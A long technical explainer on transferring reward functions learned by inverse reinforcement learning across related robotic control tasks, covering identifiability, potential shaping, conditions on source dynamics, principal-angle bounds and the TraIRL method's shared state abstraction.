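# Transferring learned reward functions across related robotic control tasks

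## What it means for a learned reward to transfer

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, a reward function scores each moment, and a learning algorithm shifts the robot's behaviour towards whatever scores higher. Someone has to write the reward function, and a good one is hard to write for tasks such as tying a knot or working alongside a person. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead takes demonstrations from an expert and infers a reward function that the expert could have been pursuing.

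A reward learned from demonstrations may be useful beyond the situation it came from. If it captures the expert's goal and not merely the expert's movements, engineers can use it to train a robot with a damaged leg without collecting new demonstrations. The source tasks are the versions of the task that supply demonstrations, and the target task is the version in which a robot trains on the learned reward. The reward has transferred if that robot learns to do the target task well.

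### Two simulated robots

Most of the controlled experiments use simulated robots, and two of these robots recur. The first is the Ant, a four-legged machine 75 cm tall with eight motorised joints, two to a leg. Its *state* is a list of 27 numbers giving the torso's height and orientation, the joint angles, and the velocities, including the torso's forward speed. (The newest version of the simulation adds 78 numbers for contact forces.) An *action* is a list of eight torques between −1 and 1, one for each joint. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, here the physics of the MuJoCo simulator.

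The documentation page for the Farama Foundation's *Ant* also sets out the true reward. At each step, under the default settings, the robot earns

reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.5 × (sum of the squared torques),

where the 1 is a bonus for keeping the torso at a healthy height, and the newest version subtracts a small further penalty for hard contacts. An episode runs for up to 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, and the *return* is the total true reward over the episode. An Ant that stands still and does nothing therefore earns close to 1,000, so a raw return means little until one knows what a good runner would have earned.

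A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its action in each state. In this work it is nearly always a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. A policy's *state density* describes how often it visits each state. One can picture it as the number of visits to each state over many runs, divided by the total number of steps.

The second robot, the Half Cheetah, is a simpler, two-legged runner that moves only in a vertical plane. It is controlled by six torques, and its state is described by 17 numbers. Its goal is also to run forward, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation.

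Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, created families of related tasks by disabling some of these robots' legs. With the Ant's legs numbered 0 to 3, one source task disables legs 1 and 2 and the other disables legs 0 and 3. The target tasks disable legs 1 and 3, or legs 0 and 2. For the Half Cheetah, one source task disables the rear leg and the other disables the front leg, while the target task leaves both working. The policy still sends torques to every joint, but the disabled joints do not respond. States and actions keep the same form and the goal is still to run forward, but the dynamics change.

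Changing which legs an Ant walks on changes its state densities. An expert Ant hobbling on legs 0 and 3 passes through quite different leg positions from an expert hobbling on legs 1 and 2, but their torsos move in much the same way. Gui and Doshi build their method, TraIRL, on this observation, because a reward that depends on the torso may still work when the legs change.

### From behaviour to reward

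To infer a reward, IRL needs an assumption about how an expert's behaviour depends on it. The usual choice is the maximum-entropy model. Entropy here measures how random a choice is, and the model assumes that the expert maximises reward plus the entropy of its own actions, so that it favours better actions without always taking the best one. In the form that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, the probability of action *a* in state *s* is

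π(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for the action plus all the reward and entropy that the expert can expect afterwards, with later amounts discounted. If one action beats another by 1 unit of Q, the expert takes it about 2.7 times as often; a lead of 3 units makes that about 20 times.

Modelling the expert as partly random lets IRL tolerate imperfect demonstrations. Under a model of a perfect expert, a single slightly clumsy step would rule out the correct reward. Under the maximum-entropy model, every candidate reward assigns some probability to the demonstrations, and IRL searches for the reward that makes them most likely. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a more principled defence of this model. Among all the distributions that fit the data, the one with the highest entropy has the smallest worst-case expected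 log loss if the true distribution is also in that set. "Causal" means that each choice may depend only on what has happened so far, a condition that suits robots.

In practice, the algorithm searches in a loop. It trains a policy on the current estimate of the reward and compares the states the policy visits with those the expert visited. It then raises the reward where the expert spent more time and lowers it where the policy did. Once the two match, the demonstrations provide no further corrections. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) is one of several methods that apply this directly to state densities. It adjusts the reward until the learner's state density matches the expert's, and it needs only the states the expert visited, not the actions.

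Few of the experts in these experiments are people. Gui and Doshi create theirs by training a policy on the true reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy, and then hide that reward from the IRL method. The method's model of the expert is therefore nearly correct by construction, which somewhat inflates the results. The model would be less accurate for a human teacher who tires or has habits unrelated to the task.

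Even demonstrations from a perfect expert do not determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, and many less trivial rewards (potential shaping is the best-known way of producing them) lead to the same best behaviour in the source task. Under new dynamics, these rewards sometimes lead to different best behaviour, and then it matters a great deal which one the algorithm returned.

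### Why not copy the policy

When demonstrations are available, the obvious alternative to learning a reward is to imitate the expert's actions. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that imitation can work well in the demonstration environment, and that the reason to use IRL is to transfer to a new one.

A copied policy's torques are right only for the dynamics under which it learned them. Applying torque at the front hip makes sense because it swings the leg forward. If the hip does not respond, the Ant enters a state that its training never covered, where the network's output is more or less arbitrary, and the next state is even further from those it trained on. A reward such as "move the torso forward" does not refer to the hips, so it remains a sensible target for learning, and a new policy trained on it can find another gait.

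Fu and colleagues tested this by taking demonstrations from an intact Ant, then disabling and shrinking its two front legs. To copy the demonstrated behaviour, they used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the expert's. The GAIL policy was close to optimal on the intact robot, but on the disabled Ant it scored −58.8 and did not move forward. A new policy trained on the reward from their own method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), scored 130.3. With this policy, the robot turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that was not in the demonstrations.

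That is good evidence that a reward can carry something a policy does not. It is weaker evidence that the learned reward was right, because the policy trained on it scored only about two fifths of the 315.5 that a policy trained on the true reward scored in the same damaged body. Ni and colleagues later ran the same test with two other IRL methods and got 141.1 and 145.5, so AIRL was not the only method to fall short.

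One likely reason is that IRL returns a neural network that maps states to scores, rather than an explicit goal such as "move the torso forward". Nothing in the source demonstrations stops that network from rewarding the expert's leg angles along with its speed, because the two occur together on the source robot. A robot whose front legs hang limp can't reproduce those angles, so rewarding them pulls the new policy away from any gait that would work.

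### How a target can differ from its sources

In the simplest version of the problem, only the dynamics change. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines the source and target tasks as having the same states, actions, reward and starting conditions, though they may differ in how actions change the state and in how much later rewards count. Under this definition, a reward exists that is correct for both tasks. The disabled-leg tasks nearly fit the definition, as do tasks where friction or mass changes.

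*Transfer Learning in Robotics* (Jaquier, Welle et al., 2023) sorts transfer problems by whether the robot, the environment or the task changes, and by how many of these change at once. For learned rewards, it helps to divide environment changes further, because a heavier limb and a rearranged room cause different difficulties.

A change of *goal* is a change in what counts as success. In one example from Gui and Doshi, a simulated assistive arm learns a reward from feeding a disabled person and must then scratch the person's itch. Both tasks require moving the tool precisely to a spot on the body, but the spot differs, and the feeding data don't show where the itch is. Gui and Doshi therefore had to add a hand-written bonus for reaching it, so the reward in the target task is partly learned and partly specified.

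The objects and scene can change while the robot and goal stay the same. In a small maze that Fu and colleagues built, the agent must go around a wall on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards. The goal has not moved, so a reward for reaching it still works, but a reward for following the demonstrated path leads the agent into the wall.

Transferring a reward to a robot with a different body is harder to define and to solve. The Ant's state has 27 numbers and the Half Cheetah's has 17, so a reward function that takes the Ant's state as input can't be evaluated on the Half Cheetah's. Judging whether the Ant's reward suits the Half Cheetah first requires a way to translate one robot's states into the other's.

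The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) treats the layout of obstacles around an assistive robot as part of its dynamics, which is defensible because obstacles limit what an action can achieve. More importantly, changes compound. Gui and colleagues tested the earlier TraIRL method on four simulated robots, scoring each new policy as a fraction of an expert's return. TraIRL scored 0.96 to 0.98 when the goal was fixed and only the dynamics varied. When the target combined a dynamics setting and a goal that had not appeared together in the sources, its score fell to between 0.50 and 0.57, even though it had access to a fifth of the states from one expert run in the target. This drop is expected because TraIRL was built for a fixed goal, but it shows that successful transfer to a robot with disabled legs is weak evidence that a reward will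 transfer to a new goal.

Transfer can do harm when tasks have very little in common. Jaquier and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that has to kick a ball and reuses experience from two fixed arms that place boxes on a conveyor belt. The humanoid may end up worse off than if it had started from nothing.

### Judging the transfer

The standard procedure separates learning the reward from using it. In Gui and Doshi's version, the IRL method receives 50 expert runs from each source task and learns one reward from all of them. They then freeze that reward, substitute it for the target task's true reward, and train a SAC policy from scratch until it stops improving. Finally, they run the policy for 10 episodes and compare its average return under the true reward with that of an expert trained on the true reward in the same task.

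The last comparison matters because returns are not on a common scale. TraIRL's reward produced a return of 5,835 on the intact Half Cheetah, the target, while the method reached 4,404 and 4,359 on its two sources. Much of that gap arises because a Half Cheetah with two working legs runs faster. As a share of the expert's return in each environment, the figures are 91 per cent on the target and 87 and 79 per cent on the sources.

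The expert also helps diagnose why a policy performs poorly in the target. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates two possible sources of error there, the reward estimate and the learner's imperfect knowledge of the target's dynamics. If the same algorithm does well on the true reward in the same target, the learned reward is the more likely cause.

To test transfer, the reward should be frozen and a new policy trained on it from scratch, because some methods that seem to learn a reward do not leave a usable one behind. GAIL, for example, uses a classifier to guide the policy throughout training. Fu and colleagues point out that once the imitation is perfect, the learner's behaviour is indistinguishable from the expert's, so the ideal classifier outputs 0.5 for every state and action and cannot guide the training of a new policy.

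A good return on the source tasks is weak evidence that a learned reward will transfer. IRL adjusts the reward until the learner behaves like the expert *on the sources*, so success there shows mainly that the optimisation worked. A reward for forward speed can produce that behaviour, and so may a reward for particular leg positions. Gui and Doshi combined their shared features with successor feature matching, an IRL method that uses predictions of the features a policy will meet later on. On the two Ant sources, this combination earned 3,003 and 2,851, about level with TraIRL's 2,714 and 2,937. On the two targets, it earned 72 and 53, against TraIRL's 2,918 and 3,157. The comparison somewhat disadvantages successor feature matching, because its predictions depend on the source dynamics and Gui and Doshi did not retrain them in the target. Still, nobody could have predicted the gap from the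 source scores.

In a second case, Gui and Doshi changed TraIRL itself by removing the part of the training that forces the shared features to retain enough information to reconstruct the robot's state. Returns on the Half Cheetah source tasks fell by only 5 to 7 per cent, but the return on the target task fell from 5,835 to 1,084. An engineer who tested only on the source tasks might well have accepted the small loss there to get a simpler system.

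Scores on the source tasks give little warning that a learned reward will fail to transfer, so most of the work lies in decisions made before and after learning it. Researchers first choose which source tasks to demonstrate. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that rewards can transfer when the experts act under sufficiently different dynamics, then examines which dynamics justify another demonstration. Researchers must then decide which state features the reward may depend on and how to keep one source from dominating the others. Once the reward is learned and frozen, they need to test it in conditions that could reveal a failure to transfer. If it fails, they must decide how much information from the target task to use, and how to use it.

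## Choosing which source tasks to learn from

Demonstrations are expensive, so an engineer usually collects them in only a few versions of a task and has to decide which ones. Spending the whole budget on one convenient version often fails, because demonstrations under any single set of dynamics leave part of the reward undetermined, and more demonstrations under the same dynamics do not determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited.

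### What one set of dynamics hides

For a maximum-entropy expert, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much stays hidden. Take a task with n states and k actions. A reward that depends on both is a table of n × k numbers. The expert's policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. Given the policy π, one can choose any function v of the state, and the reward

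r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

makes π optimal. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much the next step counts relative to this one. The function v is then the expert's *value function*, the total it expects to collect from each state onwards. An expert's choices show how good an action is altogether, but not how much of the benefit comes at once and how much comes from where the action leads.

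Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, exploits this gap. It takes any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The robot gains γΦ(s′) when it enters a state and loses Φ(s′) one step later. After discounting, these amounts cancel, and over a long run only −Φ of the starting state remains. This shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

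A small example shows how this can go wrong. A cart has a green button that sends it to the dock and a red button that sends it to the yard, wherever it is. The true reward is 1 for each step at the dock and 0 at the yard, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 1 at the dock and 0 at the yard.

| Place and button | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dock, green | 1 | 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9 |
| Dock, red | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
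| Yard, green | 0 | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Yard, red | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

Under either reward, pressing green has a Q-value 0.9 higher than pressing red in both places, so a maximum-entropy expert presses green 71 per cent of the time. A learner therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards from any number of demonstrations. Yet the shaped reward now rewards pressing green and no longer depends on the dock.

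Suppose someone swaps the wires so that green leads to the yard. A cart trained on the true reward learns to press red and spends 71 per cent of its time at the dock, compared with 29 per cent for a cart trained on the shaped table, which keeps pressing green.

The damage depends on how the learned reward is stored. If the reward function took the state the cart reaches as an input, it would recompute γΦ(s′) after the rewiring, and the shaping would remain harmless. But a table indexed by state and action keeps the values computed under the old wiring. Fu and colleagues make the same point for deterministic dynamics, noting that once an action leads to a different state, the stored reward is no longer a shaped version of the true one.

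Adding the same constant to every entry of the reward leaves the best policy unchanged under all dynamics, at least in tasks that run indefinitely, as these do. Researchers therefore count a reward as *identified* when the evidence determines it up to an added constant.

### Restricting the reward to states

Requiring the reward to depend only on the cart's location solves the problem in the cart example. This rules out the button reward, which depends on the button pressed. A reward based on location leads an expert to press green 71 per cent of the time only if it is exactly 1 higher at the dock than at the yard.

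AIRL builds this restriction into its training. Like GAIL, it trains a policy against a classifier, but the classifier has to take the form

D = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where π is the learner's policy and g and h are two neural networks. If f could be any function of state and action, it would end up as the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, a reward that pays the robot for copying. Splitting f in two gives the shaping somewhere else to go. For deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends on the state alone, Fu and colleagues prove that g settles on the true reward and h on the expert's value function, each up to a constant. The engineer then keeps g and discards h.

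The proof also requires the source dynamics to be *decomposable*, which means that every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

A walker that strictly alternates between left-foot and right-foot states fails this condition. Adding c to the reward in every left-foot state and subtracting c/γ in every right-foot state doesn't change its behaviour, because the changes cancel over each pair of steps. The demonstrations therefore can't reveal these changes. In a target where the robot can stand still, the altered reward would encourage it to balance on its left foot. Letting the source robot pause for a step links the two groups of states and removes the problem.

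In a test with 16 states, four actions and random dynamics, AIRL recovered the true reward when it learned a function of state alone. When it learned a function of state and action, it recovered a shaped reward, and after Fu and colleagues replaced the dynamics, a policy trained on that reward did only slightly better than acting at random. Using a state-only reward doesn't help if the method fails for other reasons. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps, scored −44.8 on the disabled Ant with a state-action reward and −43.4 with a state-only one.

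Restricting the learned reward to states lowers performance when the true reward also depends on actions, as it does with the Ant's torque penalty. In imitation without transfer on the intact robots, state-only AIRL scored 1,089 on the Ant and 892 on the Half Cheetah, while the unrestricted version scored 1,239 and 1,840.

Decomposability also guarantees less than it first appeared to. Cao and colleagues show that a system with only one action can satisfy it, even though watching an expert with no choices reveals nothing about the reward. They show that the condition is sufficient when the dynamics are deterministic, or when each state offers enough actions with distinct effects. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also identifies dynamics that satisfy decomposability but still prevent AIRL from extracting a transferable reward. It replaces the condition with a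 requirement on the rank of the source's transition matrix, the table of probabilities of moving between states.

### Watching experts under different dynamics

The alternative is to leave the reward unrestricted and add another source task. In the cart example, an expert with the swapped wiring presses red 71 per cent of the time. An expert following the button reward would favour green, so this second set of demonstrations rules that reward out.

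The general argument starts from the formula for rewards that fit one expert. If two experts pursue the same reward under different dynamics, their two versions of the formula must agree:

log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γE₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γE₂[v₂(s′)]

for every state and action, where E₁ and E₂ average over the next state in each source. The policies and dynamics are known, so this is a set of n × k linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂. When the only freedom left in the solution is a constant, a single reward (again up to a constant) explains both experts. Cao and colleagues proved that two sources are enough whenever their dynamics differ in the right way. Two experts who discount the future differently can sometimes do the same job under a single set of dynamics, although that is hard to arrange with a robot.

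*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. For each action, each source has a matrix I − γT, where I is the identity matrix and T holds the probabilities of moving between states under that action. The test places the two sources' matrices side by side and stacks the results for all the actions. The two experts identify the reward if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1.

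This *rank condition* is easy to satisfy. In 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time. The condition also held for a grid of 100 cells where the sources differed only in the probability that a move went astray, which was 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other. However, Cao and colleagues warned that estimation errors could make the answer unreliable if the equations were nearly degenerate, and Rolland and colleagues derived a safety margin for transition probabilities estimated from samples.

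### A reward that passes the test and fails

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a small example of what can go wrong, with two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In one source, the robot goes to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the other, it goes to state 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises that probability by a small amount β.

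Suppose that IRL returns the true reward with its sign flipped, so that state 1 gives a reward of −1. In the source where actions have no effect, an expert picks actions at random under any reward that depends only on the state, so the flipped reward fits the expert's choices as well as the true one. In the other source, the choice of action matters very little. With β = 0.01, an expert pursuing the true reward takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8 per cent of the time, and one pursuing the flipped reward about 50.2 per cent. Telling the two rewards apart would take roughly a hundred thousand observed choices.

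The rank condition still holds for every β above zero, so someone with perfect knowledge of both policies could solve the equations and reject the flipped reward. But with any realistic number of demonstrations, there is almost no evidence for an IRL method to use in choosing the correct sign. Restricting the reward to states does not help, because both rewards already depend on the state alone, and the source whose actions have no effect even satisfies decomposability.

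The target makes the mistake expensive. Here state 1 is permanent once reached, and the robot in state 0 can either stay or move there. The true reward favours moving at once. A robot trained on the flipped reward stays put about 96 per cent of the time at each step. Averaged over the two possible starting states, it loses about 4.81 in discounted reward and entropy, out of roughly 16.2 for the best policy. (The published definition of the target has a slip in one index. As printed, it would give a loss of about 1.1, while 4.81 follows if state 1 is the permanent one.)

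### Measuring how much two sources differ

The rank condition is either met or not, but an engineer needs a measure of degree, for which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose *principal angles*. For a given set of dynamics, the changes to the reward table that leave the expert's behaviour the same are called potential shapings. They form a flat subspace of the space of all reward tables, like a plane through the origin in ordinary space. A change that lies in the subspaces of both sources leaves both experts' behaviour the same. If the subspaces nearly coincide in some direction, a change in that direction hardly changes either expert's behaviour.

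The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the ones already chosen in their respective subspaces, and later angles are defined the same way until one subspace has no directions left. θ₁ is always zero because adding a constant to the reward cannot be detected under any dynamics. θ₂ is therefore the informative angle, and it is greater than zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

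Their main theorem concerns a learned reward under which both source experts are nearly optimal, each falling short by at most ε̂. A policy trained on that reward, under any dynamics whatever, then falls short under the true reward by at most

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the size of the task, the range of the rewards and how random the expert is.

In the proof, each source confines the learned reward to a narrow strip around the true one, which extends indefinitely in the directions that source can't detect. The reward must lie where the two strips cross. If they cross at right angles, the overlap is a small square. The closer they are to parallel, the longer the overlap becomes, and a reward at the far end of it may be badly wrong. The length of the overlap grows as 1/sin(θ₂/2), and the possible loss grows as the square of that length.

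Because of the square, the bound is much looser at small angles, about 66 times looser at 10 degrees than at 90. The table below applies the definition to the examples so far.

| Pair of sources | θ₂ | 1/sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Subspaces at right angles, apart from the constant | 90° | 2 |
| Cart, with the buttons swapped in one source | 84° | 2.2 |
| Cart, with each button doing the opposite one time in ten in one source | 6° | about 340 |
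| Two-state example with β = 0.01 | 0.4° | about 98,000 |

All four pairs satisfy the rank condition. The faulty buttons are the main practical concern, because an engineer could easily regard a 10 per cent fault rate as a worthwhile variation, but by this measure it adds about 150 times less information than swapping the wires.

A second source can also have very different dynamics from the first and add nothing, because it helps only if the two differ in how the robot's choices affect the outcome. In the two-state example, a source that leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 and one that leads there with probability 0.25 would leave the same rewards indistinguishable, because they differ only in β. The same holds for any disturbance that shifts the outcome equally in every state and for every action.

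### Transfer from a single source

Sometimes there is only one source, and a transferable reward may still be within reach if the target is close to it. For a reward learned under dynamics P₀ and used under dynamics P, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss by

ε = (2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max},

where D is the largest distance between any two candidate rewards and θ_max is the largest of the principal angles between P₀ and P. More demonstrations shrink ε̂ and with it the term on the left. They do nothing to the term on the right, which sets a floor under the bound that only a closer target, or a narrower set of candidate rewards, can lower.

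A large angle therefore helps when it is between two sources, but hurts when it is between a single source and its target. Small changes in the dynamics guarantee small angles, but the guarantee weakens as the discount factor γ rises and the robot gives more weight to later rewards. The sine of θ_max is at most γ/(1 − γ), times the square root of the number of states per action, times the size of the change in the dynamics. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99.

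### The windy gridworld

To test the theory, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a six-by-six grid in which an agent moves up, down, left or right and the wind sometimes pushes it one cell further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Both winds had the same probability of pushing the agent, set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Each of the ten runs picked ten combinations of cell and action at random and gave each a reward of +1 or −1. Each expert provided between a thousand and a million demonstrations, all 100 steps long.

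They then trained new policies on the learned rewards in two target tasks. One had a constant south wind. The other had no wind, but its controls were rotated, so that pressing right moved the agent down, pressing down moved it left, and so on.

A stronger wind gave a larger θ₂ between the two sources, along with a learned reward closer to the true one and a smaller loss in both targets. The effect was larger with the rotated controls. That fits the cart example, since rotating the controls changes where every action leads, which makes a reward that has absorbed the source's action effects misleading.

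The results support the direction of the theorem, but they also show that learning an unrestricted reward on a grid of 36 cells takes a thousand to a million demonstrations, far more than anyone would collect on a real robot. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to overfitting, in which IRL matches the particular states and actions in the sample, including sampling noise.

They also noticed that when θ₂ was small, the learned reward depended heavily on the random seed. This suggests a simple check for anyone who can't compute an angle, which is to run the reward learning with several different seeds and compare the rewards after allowing for constants. If the runs match the experts equally well but return clearly different rewards, the source tasks probably don't fully determine the reward. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that they do, because the runs may share a bias.

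### Covering what the target needs

An engineer with a particular target task in mind needs only the parts of the reward that affect behaviour there, which is often less than the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that two source tasks suffice exactly when demonstrations from an expert in the target task would not narrow down the reward any further. The engineer can check this without any target demonstrations, using another rank calculation on the three sets of dynamics.

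Rolland and colleagues show why the weaker goal matters with their own version of the windy gridworld. They made the current wind direction part of the state, which gave 400 states, and had the wind change at random regardless of what the agent did. No number of experts can fully identify the reward in such a task, because their choices don't affect the wind and so can't reveal what a change of wind is worth. The same applies to any variable that evolves entirely on its own, which for a robot might be the daylight or the speed of a conveyor belt. However, the reward learned from four experts under different wind patterns produced the optimal policy under patterns that none of them had faced, and further experts added nothing. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four comes from the number of wind directions.

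Source tasks should differ from one another in what the robot's actions do, and together they should cover whatever the target task will require. For a legged robot, two sources that disable different legs are better than two that disable the same legs on slightly different floors. With different legs disabled, a torque at a given hip moves the body in one source and does nothing in the other, so a reward for that torque can't explain both experts' behavior. If the target also requires the robot to carry a load whose weight changes which actions are worthwhile, at least one source should include a load.

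An engineer with a reasonable model of the dynamics can apply the rule quantitatively by computing θ₂ for every pair of candidate sources before collecting any demonstrations. The calculation is a standard matrix decomposition, and its error grows only in proportion to the error in the model. With more than two sources, the theorem still holds using the largest θ₂ among the pairs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this bound may be loose, since three mediocre pairs can together determine a reward that no single pair determines.

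### How far the theory reaches

These results apply to tasks with a finite number of states and actions. The Ant's joint angles and torques vary continuously, so the theory does not define an angle between two disabled-leg Ant tasks, and advice about them is based on analogy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect their proofs to extend to continuous tasks but have not yet extended them.

The bound is useful for comparing sources, but its constant is too large for predicting a loss, even for small tasks. For the standard maximum-entropy expert, the constant in front of ε̂ includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ), and e raised to the reward range times 2/(1 − γ). With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ at 0.9 and the usual weight on entropy, these two factors alone multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. The constant grows as the expert becomes less random, because an expert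 who almost never takes an inferior action reveals little about how inferior it is. Using Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness, removes the exponential, but the constant is still large.

The conditions in both theorems are sufficient but not necessary. A pair of sources with a small θ₂ may still yield a reward that transfers well, either because the method happened to find a good one or because the target does not depend on the ambiguous part of the reward.

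The theory also assumes that the experts share one reward, that they are nearly optimal for it, and that they visit every state at least some minimum fraction of the time. An expert's shortcomings add an error that more demonstrations can't remove. The assumption about visits is the hardest to meet on a robot, because a good runner uses only a small fraction of the possible postures. A reward for the expert's leg angles, the fault suspected in the disabled-Ant experiment, can remain in the learned reward for that reason alone. More varied sources also help here by widening the range of postures in the data, a benefit that doesn't depend on the algebra of shaping.

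Work from 2025 and 2026 has begun to relax some of these demands. Villin and colleagues aim for transfer to a fixed list of dynamics rather than to all possible dynamics. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they measure how much a target's best policy depends on the directions of the reward that the demonstrations so far have left uncertain. Under these assumptions, the loss across the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of demonstrations. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, it shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations. For dynamics outside the list, the faster rate still holds, but only down to an error that more data can't remove. The method also chooses the next source as it goes. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) addresses cases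 where the ambiguity can't be removed, in which one can look for decisions that hold up under any reward that fits the data.

Assuming that the reward depends on a small set of features is probably the most useful of these relaxations, because it rules out many wrong rewards. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a 400-state model of a firm deciding how much to invest. With an unrestricted reward, two experts gave a matrix of rank 552, short of the 799 needed. When the reward was restricted to a weighted sum of three known features, the same two experts were enough to identify it exactly.

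In that model, the features came from economic theory. For a robot, the method usually has to learn the features from the same demonstrations as the reward. This is in tension with the advice to choose dissimilar sources, because a method can find common features only if the experts' behaviour still looks similar when described by those features alone.

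## Learning a reward on features the source tasks share

TraIRL learns the shared features and the reward at the same time from at least two source tasks, using the states in the expert runs but not the actions. Gui and Doshi build it from four kinds of neural network. An encoder compresses each robot state into a shorter list of numbers, and a set of decoders rebuilds the state from that list. A discriminator distinguishes the experts' lists from those of the policies being trained, and a reward network turns each list into a score. TraIRL transfers only the encoder and the reward network to the target task.

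The shorter list is the *abstract state*, written z, and the mapping that produces it is the *abstraction*. The abstraction reduces the Ant's 27 numbers to 16 and the Half Cheetah's 17 to 10. If training goes well, an expert running on legs 0 and 3 produces nearly the same z values as an expert running on legs 1 and 2, so a reward that depends only on z can't favour one gait over the other.

### One encoder, several decoders

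The encoder and decoders form a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to pass data through a narrow code and reconstruct it on the other side. For each state s, the encoder outputs a probability distribution p(z | s). A z drawn from that distribution goes to the decoder for the source task that the state came from. Training maximises, summed over the sources,

average of log qᵢ(s | z) − λ × KL(p(z | s) ‖ N(0, 1)),

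where qᵢ is the decoder for source i and λ is 0.1 in the main experiments. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the state accurately. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a standard normal one, with mean 0 and variance 1. It acts as a charge on information, because z can depend on s only if the encoder's distribution moves away from the standard normal.

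Giving each source its own decoder lets the encoder leave details specific to that source out of z. The decoder for the Ant with legs 1 and 2 disabled never handles any other Ant, so its weights can store the fact that those legs hang limp. If a single decoder served both sources, z would have to carry that fact.

Nothing forces the encoder to drop information specific to one source task. None of TraIRL's losses directly compares one source's experts with another's, so sharing an encoder may make their representations overlap but doesn't guarantee it. Training for accurate reconstruction also somewhat encourages the encoder to keep this information, since the decoder can't reconstruct a working leg's position unless z records it.

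### The 1-Wasserstein distance

To train the reward, TraIRL has to measure how far a learner's behaviour is from the expert's. It compares their abstract state densities, which describe how often each policy visits each value of z. If ρ(s) is the density over ordinary states, the abstract density is

ρ(z) = ∫ p(z | s) ρ(s) ds,

which amounts to passing every visited state through the encoder and recording where the results fall.

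The *1-Wasserstein distance*, W₁, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose a learner spends half its time running at 1 metre per second and half at 3, while the expert spends half at 2 and half at 4. The average distance is smallest when each half moves up by 1 metre per second, so W₁ is 1 metre per second.

TraIRL extends f-IRL, the density-matching method of Ni and colleagues, which relies on the ratio between the two densities. Where the densities don't overlap, that ratio is zero or infinite, however near or far apart they are. W₁ still falls steadily as the learner approaches the expert, so the learner gets a useful signal from further away. (The experimental section of the TraIRL paper names a ratio-based measure, reverse KL, as the objective, but the losses and the derivation use W₁. The sentence seems to be left over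 from an earlier version in which f-IRL was one of the baselines.)

Searching over every way of moving probability in 16 dimensions is impractical, so TraIRL uses an equivalent definition:

W₁(P, Q) = maximum over D of (average of D under P − average of D under Q),

where D can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. In the running example, the function D(speed) = speed has a slope of 1. It averages 3 for the expert and 2 for the learner, which again gives a distance of 1.

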